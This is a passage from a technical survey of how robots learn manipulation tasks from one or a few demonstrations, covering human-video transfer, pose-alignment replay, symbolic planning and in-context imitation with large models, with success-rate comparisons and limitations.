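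The method depends on finding the right human clips. Suppose the video features represent moving a kettle as (1, 0) and switching on a light as (0, 1). The robot does one after the other, but a person does both at once, and the features of those frames are (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two directions. RHyME compares whole clips using *optimal transport*. It gives every frame in a clip equal weight and matches the frames of one clip to those of the other with the smallest total distance. The distance between two frames is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

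The robot clip that is half kettle and half light is at a distance of 0.29 from the two-handed human clip and 0.5 from a human clip of the kettle alone. The second distance is 0.5 because half of the robot's frames are at a distance of 0 from the kettle clip and the other half are at a distance of 1. RHyME therefore chooses the two-handed clip. Kedia and colleagues also tried a measure that finds the human frame closest to each robot frame, then checks whether the robot frame closest to that human frame is the original one. This was less accurate, because the human frame closest to a robot frame of the kettle can show both actions, and the robot frame closest to that human frame can be one of the light.

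The first test of RHyME used a simulated kitchen and 580 robot recordings, each containing four tasks. The demonstrator was a floating sphere. In the hardest setting, the sphere did two tasks at once, and the robot completed 53% of the demonstrated tasks with RHyME, compared with 1% with XSkill.

The researchers then used a real robot arm and a real human hand. They trained on 40 robot recordings, each with three tasks in a row, and about 15 minutes of human video. The test videos combined the tasks in ways that did not appear in the robot recordings.

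| Tasks in the human video | XSkill | RHyME |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 50% | 83% |
| Completed | 33% | 67% |

XSkill never attempted the light switch task, for which the human and robot features differed most. RHyME completed that task in nine of ten trials. This suggests that RHyME helped mainly with identifying what the person had done.

The robot still had to know every individual task beforehand, and the method needed human clips of each one. RHyME also relies on the robot recordings to show how to move from one task to the next. In the example of the pot and the egg, it could help a robot that had already practised both operations and the movement between them, but the robot could not learn either operation from the video.

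### Following a video of an unfamiliar skill

In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on tasks that they say require skills absent from its training. Their policy has fixed weights and takes one video of a person and a written instruction as input.

The model first learns to follow robot demonstrations, using pairs formed from 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks. It then trains on 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task.

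HOST changes what the policy has to predict during training. Suppose a person lifts a lid in one second and the robot takes three. The usual training target would be the robot's next second of movement, which covers only a third of the lift. This target has no direct connection to the next second of the video, and Chen and colleagues argue that this leads a policy to treat the video as background. HOST first aligns the two recordings by their progress through the task, then uses the part of the robot recording that corresponds to the next part of the video, so the target in this example is the whole lift.

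Their experiments separate the effects of choosing the relevant part of the video and changing the target:

| Version | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Whole video as input | 21% |
| Part of the video chosen by elapsed time | 29% |
| Part chosen by progress through the task | 45% |
| Part chosen by progress, with a matching target | 62% |

When the robot runs, the model estimates how much of the demonstrated task the robot has completed. It then predicts what the robot's cameras should see next and chooses actions that would produce those views. The predicted images show the robot's arms and surroundings, so the last step no longer has to translate from a human hand to a robot arm. A version that went straight from the video to actions succeeded 34% of the time. Adding the progress estimate raised this to 43%, and predicting future images at the same time as actions raised it to 55%. Basing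 the actions on the predicted images accounted for the rest of the improvement.

Chen and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of 50 new tasks, and HOST had some success on all of them. The 62% is its average on a subset that they also used to compare methods. The best earlier video-conditioned method reached about 19%, even though it had the same underlying model and training data. (One of the earlier methods they tested was their own reimplementation of Vid2Robot.) The best policy given only a written instruction reached about 17%.

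They also fine-tuned other robot models on 50 robot demonstrations of each new task. The best of these reached 56%, slightly below HOST with a single human video. Fine-tuning also damaged old skills, and even the least affected model kept only 43% of its earlier performance on seven familiar tasks. HOST avoids this because its weights don't change.

According to the paper, HOST acquires a skill in 29 seconds on average, while fine-tuning takes about four hours or more. The 29 seconds is essentially the time needed to record the video and excludes the extensive original training. The results are still much stronger evidence of learning from human video than success on familiar tasks would be. It is harder to judge how new the skills are, because an unfamiliar task can share grasps and movements with the 229 training tasks.

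### Correcting a copied hand path

A robot can also start by copying the person's hand movements. *DemoDiffusion* (Park, Bharadhwaj and Tulsiani, 2025) uses several cameras to reconstruct the 3D path of the hand. A manually designed rule aligns the gripper with the wrist and closes it when the thumb and fingers come together. The resulting path is only roughly right, and small errors in position can make the gripper miss an object or lose contact with it.

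DemoDiffusion corrects the path using π0, a VLA already trained on a large and varied set of robot recordings. π0 normally generates actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. DemoDiffusion starts partway through this process, from

√α · (copied action) + √(1 − α) · (random noise).

If α is 1, the robot follows the copied path. If α is 0, the starting point includes none of the person's movement, so π0 acts as it normally would. With intermediate values, π0 can adjust the path to fit the current camera images while keeping its general shape. Neither the conversion rule nor π0 needs any training on the new task.

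On eight real tasks, with ten trials each, the robot succeeded 83.8% of the time when it combined the copied path with π0, 52.5% when it followed the copied path without correction, and 13.8% when it used π0 with a written instruction. The benefit was clearest in wiping a table, where the copied path failed in all ten trials, π0 succeeded in five, and the combination succeeded in all ten.

Two features of the test somewhat inflate the 83.8% result. The person demonstrated in the robot's own scene, and the researchers then moved the target object only within a small taped area, so the hand path was already nearly correct. They also chose the amount of noise for each task based on whether π0 alone had ever succeeded at it. A user with a new task would have to test π0 first to know this.

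The method assumes that the robot can succeed by moving roughly as the person did, and at a similar speed. It can't turn a two-handed motion into a sequence for one arm. Park and colleagues also note that it doesn't produce a reusable policy that works across arbitrary variations of the task.

### Which methods need paired data

| Method | Paired human and robot data | What was new in the test | Success |
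|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Yes, 640 to 1,293 human videos per kind of task | Objects and demonstrator | 80% to 94% |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes, about 10,000 human videos | Videos and scenes, with familiar tasks | 52.8% |
| Kedia and colleagues | No, but human clips of every task | Combinations of familiar tasks | 67% of tasks in each video |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, 5,847 human videos | Tasks, including the skills they require | 62% |
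| Park and colleagues | No | Scenes and small changes in object position | 83.8% |

The robots and tasks differ too much for these success rates to rank the methods. They do show that a method can work without paired data, but it needs something in its place. RHyME needs a robot that already knows the individual tasks, and DemoDiffusion needs a motion that the robot can approximately copy. XSkill had neither pairs nor a substitute, and it failed almost completely when the demonstrator worked differently. HOST, tested on the least familiar tasks, uses pairs, and so did RoboTTT when it learned circuit assembly from human videos.

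Human–robot pairs alone are not enough either. HOST performed poorly when Chen and colleagues skipped the first training stage and used only these pairs. Success on new tasks rose steadily as they added more robot–robot data. The robot can apparently learn most of what it needs to follow a demonstration by watching other robots, and then adapt that ability with a much smaller set of human videos. They kept the human videos fixed, so the experiment does not show how few would be enough.

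Video does not convey contact forces, which matter for delicate work, and even perfect pairing cannot recover them. A person tightening a small screw may look the same whether the grip is light or firm. Chen and colleagues, who point out this limitation, suggest that demonstrators could wear gloves with touch sensors to record the difference.

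## Transfer rules built in by hand: geometry and task structure

Most of the methods so far learn from training tasks which parts of a demonstration to keep. A designer can instead specify this with a rule. For many household tasks, a good rule is that the gripper should move relative to the object as it did in the demonstration, wherever the object is now. A robot that follows this rule doesn't need training on related tasks first, but it has to locate the object accurately, and it fails when the rule doesn't suit the task.

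### Align, then replay

*Align-then-replay* methods apply the rule in three steps. The robot first finds how the object's *pose*, meaning its position and orientation, has changed since the demonstration. It then moves its gripper to the pose the gripper had relative to the object when the recorded motion began, and replays the motion from there.

Vitiello, Dreczkowski and Johns (2023) derive the calculation in *One-Shot Imitation Learning: A Pose Estimation Perspective*. Let the matrices *O* and *E* be the poses of the object and the gripper, measured from the robot's base. The gripper's pose relative to the object is *O*⁻¹*E*, and this has to be the same in the test as in the demonstration. Solving for the new gripper pose gives

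*E*_test = *O*_test *O*_demo⁻¹ *E*_demo = *T*_δ *E*_demo,

where *T*_δ is the change in the object's pose. The robot can estimate *T*_δ by comparing an image from the demonstration with one of the new scene, so it doesn't need a 3D model of the object.

Suppose a mug stands at (40, 0) on a table, in centimetres, and the gripper begins its grasp at (50, 0), next to the handle. In the new scene the mug is at (30, 20) and has turned 90° anticlockwise. *T*_δ turns each point (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*) and adds (30, −20), which moves the mug to its new position. It moves the gripper's starting point to (0, 50) + (30, −20) = (30, 30), again 10 centimetres from the mug on the handle's side. A recorded movement of (−4, 0) towards the mug rotates to (0, −4), which is still towards the mug.

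Small errors in *T*_δ can make a replayed motion fail. Vitiello and colleagues deliberately displaced the gripper before replaying a motion in about 1,500 real trials. From the results, they calculated that a pose error of about 2° or 2 centimetres would cut average success on ten tasks to about 50%. Rotation errors have such a large effect because the camera is far from the object. At 80 centimetres, a 2° rotation about the camera shifts the gripper by 2.8 centimetres.

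Their best system succeeded in 78% of trials, even though its pose estimates in simulation were off by more than 9° and 9 centimetres on average. The researchers found that errors in rotation and translation often partly cancel. In the example above, a 2° rotation error about the mug itself moves the gripper by only 0.35 centimetres. Success rates ranged from 100% for grasping a can to 20% for putting a plug into a socket.

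### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to many tasks. Its system, MT3, stores each demonstration with a short text description. When it receives an instruction, it finds the demonstrations of that skill and selects the one whose object is most similar in shape and pose to the object in front of the robot. It then aligns the robot arm with the object and replays the demonstrated motion. The instruction already identifies the task, so the demonstration only has to show how to do it.

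The researchers compared MT3 with behavioural cloning on a real robot. They tried cloning and retrieval for each of the two phases, alignment and interaction, which gave four combinations. A fifth method cloned the whole movement with a single policy. They taught 12 tasks with 1 to 50 demonstrations each, and also tested the methods on 8 tasks with new objects.

With three demonstrations per task, MT3 outperformed every other method, even when the others had 50. Even without retrieval, cloning the two phases of the movement separately worked better than cloning the whole movement. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, this split improved data efficiency about tenfold. Between 10 and 50, however, the split methods levelled off while the single cloned policy improved faster. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single policy to overtake them eventually, though it had not done so by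 the end of the experiment.

The cloned policies learned to act only from these demonstrations and from simulated approaches to the objects, while MT3's pose estimator had already trained on other simulated objects. The comparison also leaves out meta-learned policies and pretrained robot models. It is strong evidence that the built-in rule beats ordinary cloning when data are scarce, but it doesn't show how the rule compares with a learned one-shot imitator.

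The researchers then recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, which took 17 hours and involved 402 objects. With the objects in new positions, MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of trials. On 100 further tasks with new objects from familiar categories, it used the closest stored demonstration and succeeded in 68%. The tasks included ironing shorts and unzipping a handbag. MT3 had not practiced either, so the demonstration supplied the motor skill as well as the goal. The demonstration-conditioned policies of 2017 and 2018 could not get motor skills from the demonstration because they had to learn them from the training tasks.

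An evaluator traced 22.3% of MT3's failures on the 1,000 tasks to retrieving the wrong demonstration, 19.5% to errors in separating the object from its background, and 23.9% to errors in pose estimation. Another 20.2% occurred in tasks with a held object, when the object sat differently in the gripper than in the demonstration. Most of these failures happened before or at the start of the replay.

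### Matching only the part that matters

Aligning a whole object can fail when success depends on a small part of it. MT3 sometimes failed to account for a kettle's spout and approached the kettle from the opposite side. *One-Shot Imitation Learning with Invariance Matching for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang and Boularias, 2024) addresses this with IMOP, which learns which part of the scene to align but calculates the alignment with a fixed formula.

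IMOP looks for an *invariant region*, a set of points that keep the same position relative to the gripper in every scene where the same action is correct. Let *T*ᵢ and *T*ⱼ be the correct gripper poses in two such scenes. A point *p* in the first scene belongs to the region if every such second scene contains a point *q* for which

‖*T*ᵢ⁻¹*p* − *T*ⱼ⁻¹*q*‖ < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. If the robot always grasps a cup by its handle, the handle is in the same place relative to the gripper each time and belongs to the region. A bowl that is 20 centimetres from the gripper in one scene and 35 in another does not.

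IMOP copies a series of key poses from the demonstration instead of replaying the whole path. At each step, one network selects the moment of the demonstration that best matches the current scene. Another marks the invariant region at that moment and matches its points to points in the current scene. A least-squares calculation then finds the gripper pose that brings the matched points closest together, and a motion planner moves the gripper there.

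Zhang and Boularias trained IMOP on 18 tasks from RLBench, a simulated robot benchmark, with 100 recordings of each. Given one demonstration of each of 22 new tasks, IMOP succeeded 41.3% of the time. A standard policy fine-tuned on the same demonstrations succeeded 29.8% of the time, but its success rate on the original tasks fell from 62.9% to under 5%. IMOP, like HOST, avoids this forgetting.

The formula needs distinctive points to match. IMOP succeeded only 8% of the time at opening a box, whose flat lid has few such points, and 12% at switching on a lamp, whose switch is very small. The fine-tuned policy did better on both tasks.

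### Splitting long tasks

*ManiLong-Shot* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends IMOP to longer tasks by adding a rule for dividing manipulation into phases. Each time the robot handles an object, it approaches with an open gripper, closes the gripper, and then moves or places the object. The system finds these phases in a demonstration from changes in the gripper and the speed of the arm's joints. It then predicts and matches an invariant region for each phase.

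The researchers trained the system on 10 short tasks and tested it on 20 unseen tasks with 6 to 12 phases each. It succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 7.4% for IMOP. The abstract calls this a 22.8% relative improvement, but the difference is 22.8 percentage points, and the success rate is about four times IMOP's. Three conventional policies, each fine-tuned on five demonstrations per task, succeeded between 4% and 5% of the time.

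Success rates varied widely between tasks. ManiLong-Shot took an item out of a drawer in 76% of trials and put an item into one in 65.3%, but built a block pyramid in only 8%. Both drawer tasks share a scene with a training task. ManiLong-Shot also tested a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, for finding the phases. It did worse than the simple rule at every difficulty level because its answers were unstable.

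*Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks* (Wichitwechkarn, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model with more success. The model divides a demonstration into steps and chooses an image for each step that the robot should align with. The robot moves its gripper until the view from its wrist camera matches that image, usually after six to eight corrections, and then replays the rest of the step. Without training a new model, the method succeeded in 82.5% of trials on four tasks, including stacking three blocks and putting a tea bag in a cup. This result is hard to compare with ManiLong-Shot's because the researchers chose their own tasks and ran only ten trials of each.

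### Symbolic task structure

Designers can also specify a task's structure as named steps or facts. In 2017 Danfei Xu and colleagues introduced Neural Task Programming, which divides a demonstration into a hierarchy of smaller programs. To sort objects on a table, for example, the system might call a program for moving one object. That program calls others for picking and placing, which call fixed commands such as closing the gripper. Each program receives only the part of the demonstration that concerns it. The system learns which program to call next, but the designer supplies the basic commands, and training requires examples labelled with the hierarchy.

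A symbolic planner instead represents a scene as facts, such as "A is on B" and "C has nothing on top". Each action has preconditions and effects. The planner takes the goal from the end of the demonstration and searches for actions that reach it from the new scene, so the order of the steps can differ from the demonstration. If block A is already in place, the planner skips the step of placing it.

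The weak point is translating camera images into facts. A classifier trained on few tasks may label a block as both on the table and on another block, and an ordinary planner cannot handle that contradiction. In 2019 De-An Huang and colleagues proposed a *continuous relaxation* of the planner, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of forcing each fact to be true or false. If an action needs two blocks to be clear, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the planner can treat the action as about 72% likely to be possible. This makes planning more tolerant of perception errors, but the designer still has to define the facts and actions, and the planner cannot represent a task that depends on anything else, such as how firmly to press.

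### Instant Policy, which learns from generated tasks

*Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024) combines a hand-built representation of geometry with a learned policy. It represents the demonstrations, the current scene and the robot's possible next actions as one graph. The nodes are points on the objects and the gripper, and the edges record their relative positions. Each possible action appears as a copy of the gripper where that action would move it. Like π0, the network starts from noise and refines the actions until they fit the rest of the graph.

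The policy trains on *pseudo-tasks*, which a program generates without human demonstrations. The program places random objects in a simulator and chooses a few points on or near them for the gripper to visit in order. It then rearranges the objects and repeats the sequence, producing several demonstrations of the same arbitrary task. The policy receives all but one of these demonstrations as context and learns to predict the actions in the remaining one. The movements don't have to be physically possible, because the policy is learning to follow a demonstration rather than to do any particular task.

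After training on roughly 700,000 such trajectories, Instant Policy succeeded in 71% of trials on 24 simulated tasks. Three other designs trained on the same data reached 34% to 38%, so the graph evidently helped. Adding 20 ordinary demonstrations of each of 12 tasks raised success to 97% on those tasks and 82% on the other 12. On a real robot, after some fine-tuning on five other tasks, it succeeded in 88.75% of trials on 16 tasks.

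These results use two demonstrations per task. With one, success in simulation was 12% lower, and the difference was larger when the test object had a shape not seen in the demonstrations. Across four real tasks, with each demonstration on a different object, success was 40% with one demonstration, 52.5% with two, 85% with three and 90% with four. A single example may not show which features of the objects matter, and several examples help the policy identify them.

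The pseudo-tasks bring some of the designer's bias into the training data. Vosylius and Johns's generator favours movements that resemble grasping and placing, and it doesn't simulate contact forces, though they suggest that enough random variation could in theory cover every task the robot might meet. Success eventually stopped improving with more training, and enlarging the network from 117 to 178 million parameters made little difference. They conclude that the policy needs more varied and realistic data, and report that it lacks the precision for tight fits and complex contact.

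### Where the rule breaks

Repeating the gripper's motion relative to one object isn't always enough. To push a box up against a second box, for example, the gripper must follow a path that depends on where both boxes are. Vitiello and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle such tasks, and argue that one demonstration leaves them ambiguous anyway.

Differences in shape cause another problem, since a robot that has seen a person hang up a mug might have to hang up a teapot. *POIL* handles this by aligning only the part that matters for the task, which the user names. A vision-language model finds the handle of each object, and the system matches points on one handle to points on the other. It then transfers the movement of those points, so the robot doesn't have to hold the teapot the way the demonstrator held the mug. The two parts still need similar shapes, and when the rack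 also changes shape, the user has to click on a few matching points.

POIL also replaces *open-loop* replay, in which the robot doesn't correct its motion using what it sees along the way. Cameras track each point *x*ᵢ on the handle, and the controller aims for the velocity

*v*ᵢ = *ẋ*ᵢ* + η(*x*ᵢ* − *x*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ* is the point's place on the transferred path and *ẋ*ᵢ* is its recorded velocity. If someone knocks the handle 3 centimetres to one side and η is 0.5 per second, the second term pulls it back at 1.5 centimetres per second while the first keeps it moving forward. The controller then finds the single movement of the gripper that best fits all the points.

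For a rigid object in a firm grip, the researchers prove that the last phase of the motion converges to the goal from almost any orientation. The guarantee covers only execution, so if the system has matched the wrong points, the controller will still converge, but to the wrong goal.

Tasks that involve contact are harder because the correct motion can depend on how an object responds. A recording may show a door handle turning by 40°, but another door's handle may need to turn 60°, so following the recorded path more accurately would not help.

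Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, discard the demonstration's exact path. They build in *environmental constraints*, features of the surroundings that guide a movement, such as a drawer's rails or a door's hinge. Their policy records the type of constraint and the event that ends each step. To open a door, the robot turns the handle until the door can open, however far that is. The robot moves compliantly, so the hinge or rails determine its exact path.

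One demonstration is often not enough to identify the constraint. If a door handle is 80 centimetres from the hinge, the first 10 centimetres of its swing deviate from a straight line by only about 0.6 centimetres, so the motion could easily be mistaken for a drawer's. The robot therefore repeats the demonstration with small exploratory movements and measures the resulting forces. When the policy still fails, a person guides the arm by hand to correct it, and the system adds the correction as a new step. Li and Brock report over 90% success on seven real tasks, including opening locks with keys and assembling furniture. Because their method also uses the robot's own exploration and a few human corrections, it has more information about each task than MT3 or IMOP.

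A rule that copies positions also misses contact force, as video does, so it can't distinguish light wiping from heavy. Nie, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Contact Trajectory Prompting*, put sensors in the robot's fingertips and include the measured forces in the demonstration. A policy with fixed weights attends to this record while sensing the forces in the current run. It succeeded in 78.7% of trials at wiping, rotating and inserting unfamiliar objects, 13 percentage points more than the best alternative. Changing only the demonstration changed how hard it wiped or which way it turned a cap. But the policy learned its response to force from training demonstrations, and the researchers tested it only within the task families it had trained on.

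### Specifying the bias or learning it

A hand-written rule makes new tasks easy to add. MT3 can add a task with one more stored recording, without retraining any network. The robot's behaviour is also easier to check, because a user can overlay the demonstrated object on the current one, see whether the estimated pose is right, and stop the robot before it moves.

The drawback is that the system learns little from further data. In a second experiment, Dreczkowski and colleagues spread 150 demonstrations over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. The single cloned policy improved as the number of tasks grew. With 50 tasks it did about as well as it had with 12 tasks and 600 demonstrations, because it could learn patterns that different objects shared. MT3 improved on new objects, for which it could now find closer matches, but got worse on the objects it had seen, because it sometimes chose a recording of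 a different object in a more similar pose. MT3 also can't combine recordings, so if the right motion lies between two demonstrations, it has to replay one of them.

Zhang and Boularias made a more direct comparison with IMOP, replacing its least-squares formula with trained layers but keeping the learned matching. Success on new tasks fell from 41.3% to 29.4%. It also fell on the training tasks, from 69.6% to 58.2%, so 1,800 recordings were apparently too few for the network to learn the geometry as well as the formula expresses it. The geometry of rigid motion is the same for every object, so it is a good candidate for a built-in rule. How a backpack's flap folds or a latch resists varies between objects, so training data or feedback during the task is more useful there.

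## Large robot models prompted with a demonstration

A large language model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *In-context imitation* applies the same idea to robots. A sequence model receives a demonstration followed by the robot's own observations and actions, and predicts the next action. Duan and colleagues also gave their policy the demonstration as an input, but they designed special modules to compress and search it. In-context imitation instead uses one general-purpose network that processes the demonstration and the current run as a single sequence.

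### Imitation as next-action prediction

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction*, introduced ICRT, a transformer that works this way. At each time step, it turns the camera images and the arm's position into one token *s* and the action into another token *a*. At time *t* of a run, its input is

*s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*_T, *a*_T, *s*′₁, *a*′₁, …, *s*′_t,

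where the first part is the demonstration and the primed tokens come from the current run. The model outputs the next action *a*′_t, the robot carries it out, and the new observation joins the end of the sequence. (In practice, the model predicts the next 16 actions and blends overlapping predictions.) It stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process the demonstration again at every step.

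For training, the researchers join several recordings of the same task into one sequence. The first one or more serve as the demonstration. The loss is the absolute error of the predicted actions in the remaining recordings, with no term for tasks or goals.

This loss rewards using the demonstration only if the scene allows more than one task. Otherwise, a model that ignores the demonstration can predict the actions just as well as one that uses it.

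Fu and colleagues used about 2,000 recordings from DROID, a large collection from many laboratories in which many scenes allow only one task. They also made 1,098 recordings of their own, covering 29 tasks and six kinds of motion, and arranged all of those scenes so that several tasks were possible.

They then tested a real arm on six new pick-and-place tasks and six new poking tasks, with five trials of each and up to four distracting objects. Picking up the right object but misplacing it earned half a point. ICRT scored 79.2% on average. A policy that received an image of the goal scored 20.0%, and OpenVLA, fine-tuned and given written instructions, scored 7.5%. Goal images were especially unhelpful for poking, because the scene looks almost the same before and after the poke.

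Variations on the training show what this result depended on:

| Version of ICRT | Average score |
|---|---|
| DROID first, then the researchers' own recordings | 79.2% |
| Own recordings only | 73.3% |
| DROID only | 0% |
| Both sets mixed in one stage | 6.7% |
| Loss also covers actions in the demonstration | 22.5% |
| Starts from a pretrained language model | 58.3% |

The 22.5% is the most informative figure because that version used the same recordings and the same network. When the loss also covers the demonstration, the model has to predict actions without an earlier example to explain them, so it can only guess from the scene. Fu and colleagues suspect that this teaches the model to ignore the prompt. The 0% for DROID fits the same explanation but is weaker evidence, because the researchers' own recordings also came from the setup they used for testing. The version with a language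 model had a lower training error than the standard one but did worse on the robot, possibly because it chose actions only about 11 times per second instead of 40.

The new tasks mostly called for familiar motions. Fu and colleagues define a new task as a trained motion applied to an unfamiliar object, and in half of the test tasks the objects had also appeared in training. They also tried two untrained motions that resembled trained ones, such as grasping an object and dropping it, and the robot succeeded in two to four of five trials per task. They say it remains unclear how to get the robot to perform completely unfamiliar motions.

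Later work has kept this formulation but changed some of its parts. *A Hierarchical Spatiotemporal Action Tokenizer for In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2026), for example, replaces the simple network that turns actions into tokens.

### Longer prompts

Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so reading a prompt twice as long takes about four times the computation. Transformers can also fail on sequences longer than those in training. *RoboSSM* (Yoo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the transformer with a *state-space model*, which reads the sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size.

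Their model, Longhorn, turns each observation into a vector *x*ₜ and a key *k*ₜ. It then chooses the new memory *s* that minimises

‖*s* − *s*ₜ₋₁‖² + β‖*sk*ₜ − *x*ₜ‖².

The first term keeps the memory close to its old value, the second stores the new observation, and β, which the model computes at each step, sets the balance between them. The full version has a separate β for each component of *x*ₜ. RoboTTT's fast weights store information in much the same way, but Longhorn solves for its new memory exactly instead of taking a gradient step.

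Yoo and colleagues trained RoboSSM and a small version of ICRT with two demonstrations per prompt, then tested them with up to 32 on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. ICRT's success rate fell sharply beyond two demonstrations and collapsed on the longest prompts. RoboSSM's success rate held steady, and on one group of tasks it was highest with all 32 demonstrations. RoboSSM also worked when the researchers repeated every frame of the demonstration up to 16 times, as if the demonstrator had moved very slowly.

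RoboSSM's advantage over ICRT is less consistent when the test prompts are as long as those in training. With four demonstrations per prompt in both training and testing, RoboSSM did better on three of the four groups of unseen tasks, scoring 34.2% to ICRT's 22.5% in the study scenes, for example. ICRT did better on the fourth group, with 66.3% to RoboSSM's 57.9%. Each group had only two test tasks and 8 to 14 training tasks. On unseen tasks that required moving two objects, with half credit for moving one, RoboSSM scored about 17% and ICRT scored 0.

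RoboSSM also trains on the actions within the demonstration, a choice that badly hurt ICRT's performance. The effect may be different for RoboSSM because it never receives actions as inputs.

Yoo and colleagues also trained the same two kinds of network to follow written instructions without a demonstration. These networks did much worse on unseen tasks, succeeding at most 15% of the time in the study scenes and 2.5% in the living-room scenes. The written name of an unfamiliar task gives a network little information about what to do if it has learned only a few other names.

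### Off-the-shelf language models as imitators

A language model continues patterns in text, so it might be able to imitate a demonstration written as text, without any robot training. Di Palo and Johns tested this with GPT-4 Turbo in *Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2024). A vision network finds ten points that appear in every demonstration, such as a point on the handle of a mug, and a depth camera gives their 3D coordinates. Three more points describe each pose of the gripper. The prompt lists the object points and gripper path from every demonstration, followed by the object points in the new scene, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a new gripper path in numbers.

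With ten demonstrations of each task, this method succeeded in 68% of trials on nine real tasks, such as sweeping and pouring. A standard policy trained on camera images of the same demonstrations reached only 10%. But when Di Palo and Johns gave that policy the same points, it reached 59%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of points rather than the language model. With 40 demonstrations, the trained policy overtook GPT-4 Turbo on some tasks. The robot looked at the scene only once, before moving, so it couldn't correct its path.

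Newer language models can control a robot step by step. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every movement target for a simulated two-armed robot, while ordinary software planned the path to each target. Without a demonstration, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark and ranked above all 40 public robot policies. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded less than 2% of the time with the same software.

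The researchers then gave Astra one demonstration of each task, recorded in a different layout. They compared the results on 340 pairings of a task and a layout:

| Demonstration | Success | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | | |
| Images and gripper poses | 17.9% | 31 | 48 |
| Description in text | 12.9% | 18 | 52 |

The demonstrations did not improve Astra's overall success rate. The drop with images is small enough that chance could explain it, but the drop with text is probably real. On 15 tasks that Astra had never solved without a demonstration, it succeeded in 2 of 150 trials with images and never with text.

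Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their experiment can't confirm. Astra often understood what to do but moved too imprecisely, and one more example of the task wouldn't fix that. It may also have copied coordinates from the demonstration's layout into the new layout, much as the cloned point robot drove to an empty spot on the floor. The length and format of the prompt are other possible causes. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition only once and tested demonstrations on only one model, so the result doesn't show that language models in general can't use demonstrations.

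In fact, the same model benefited in a different system. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, had Astra direct a VLA that handled the delicate movements, and gave it tools for looking things up in a demonstration. Before acting, it reads a list of the task's phases and 16 still images. During the task, it can request a short clip of the step it is working on. The table shows results on the longest simulated tasks:

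| What Astra sees of the demonstration | Changed instruction | Swapped objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 72% |
| Still images | 86% | 74% |
| Whole video at once | 84% | 66% |
| Phases, still images and clips on request | 90% | 84% |

Across all eight groups of tasks, success rose from 92.6% to 96.5%. In one run, the gripper closed on the top of a coffee pot and failed to hold it. Astra requested the clip of the demonstrator's grasp, which showed the pot held by its handle, and then grasped the handle in its own scene. In a sample of 100 requests for clips, 68 followed a failed step.

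Showing the whole video did not help here either, consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues. The improvement came from looking at the relevant part of the video at the right time, as it did for HOST. Bao and colleagues could rely on a VLA for the motor skill, and they told Astra to find every object with its own cameras instead of reading positions from the demonstration. Either the VLA or this instruction could explain why demonstrations helped Astra in their system.

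A third system, RoboICL, from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives Astra a few demonstrations and a continuing record of the robot's recent actions and changes in the scene. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* that RoboICL leads on several manipulation benchmarks. This lead doesn't by itself show how much the demonstrations contribute, because the record of recent actions could also help.

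### GEN-1.5, which had no special training for prompts

In August 2026, two companies presented large robot models that learn from a prompt. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the first, which came from ordinary pretraining. For more than eight months, Generalist trained the model to predict the next actions in continuous stretches of activity from homes, warehouses and factories. The company did not pair demonstrations with runs, use an inner and outer loop, or change the network to encourage learning from examples.

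GEN-1.5 can hold 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and actions in its context. To teach it a task, a person places a recording of 3 to 12 seconds at the start of that context, and the robot's observations fill the rest. The recording can come from a person using a pair of handheld grippers or from an earlier run by the robot.

Generalist tested ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, working a zipper and taking money out of a wallet. The results were:

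| Adaptation to each task | Average success |
|---|---|
| One demonstration in the context | 59% |
| Ten gradient steps on five minutes of data | 83% |

The method in the second row uses five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, so it is not one-shot learning. But it needs only ten training steps, which changed the weights by less than 0.15%. On one task, a single step on one minute of data gave 66.5% success. Generalist concludes that adapting the model is close to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

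Some of its other results are examples without success rates. When the context held separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did one after the other and added the movements in between. It could also follow a recording made in a simulator, although its pretraining included no simulated data. In some cases, it could follow a demonstration by a person using bare hands.

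Generalist gives no success rate for the ten tasks without a prompt. The robot might guess what to do from seeing a closed jar or a zipped pouch, and Vid2Robot succeeded in 23% of trials when blank frames replaced the video. The demonstration does seem to affect the choice of task, since the robot could be prompted either to open the pouch or to take something out of it. It is also unclear how new the ten tasks were, because Generalist did not deliberately add them to the training data but also chose them without regard to what the data contained.

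### S1, which trained on demonstrations as prompts

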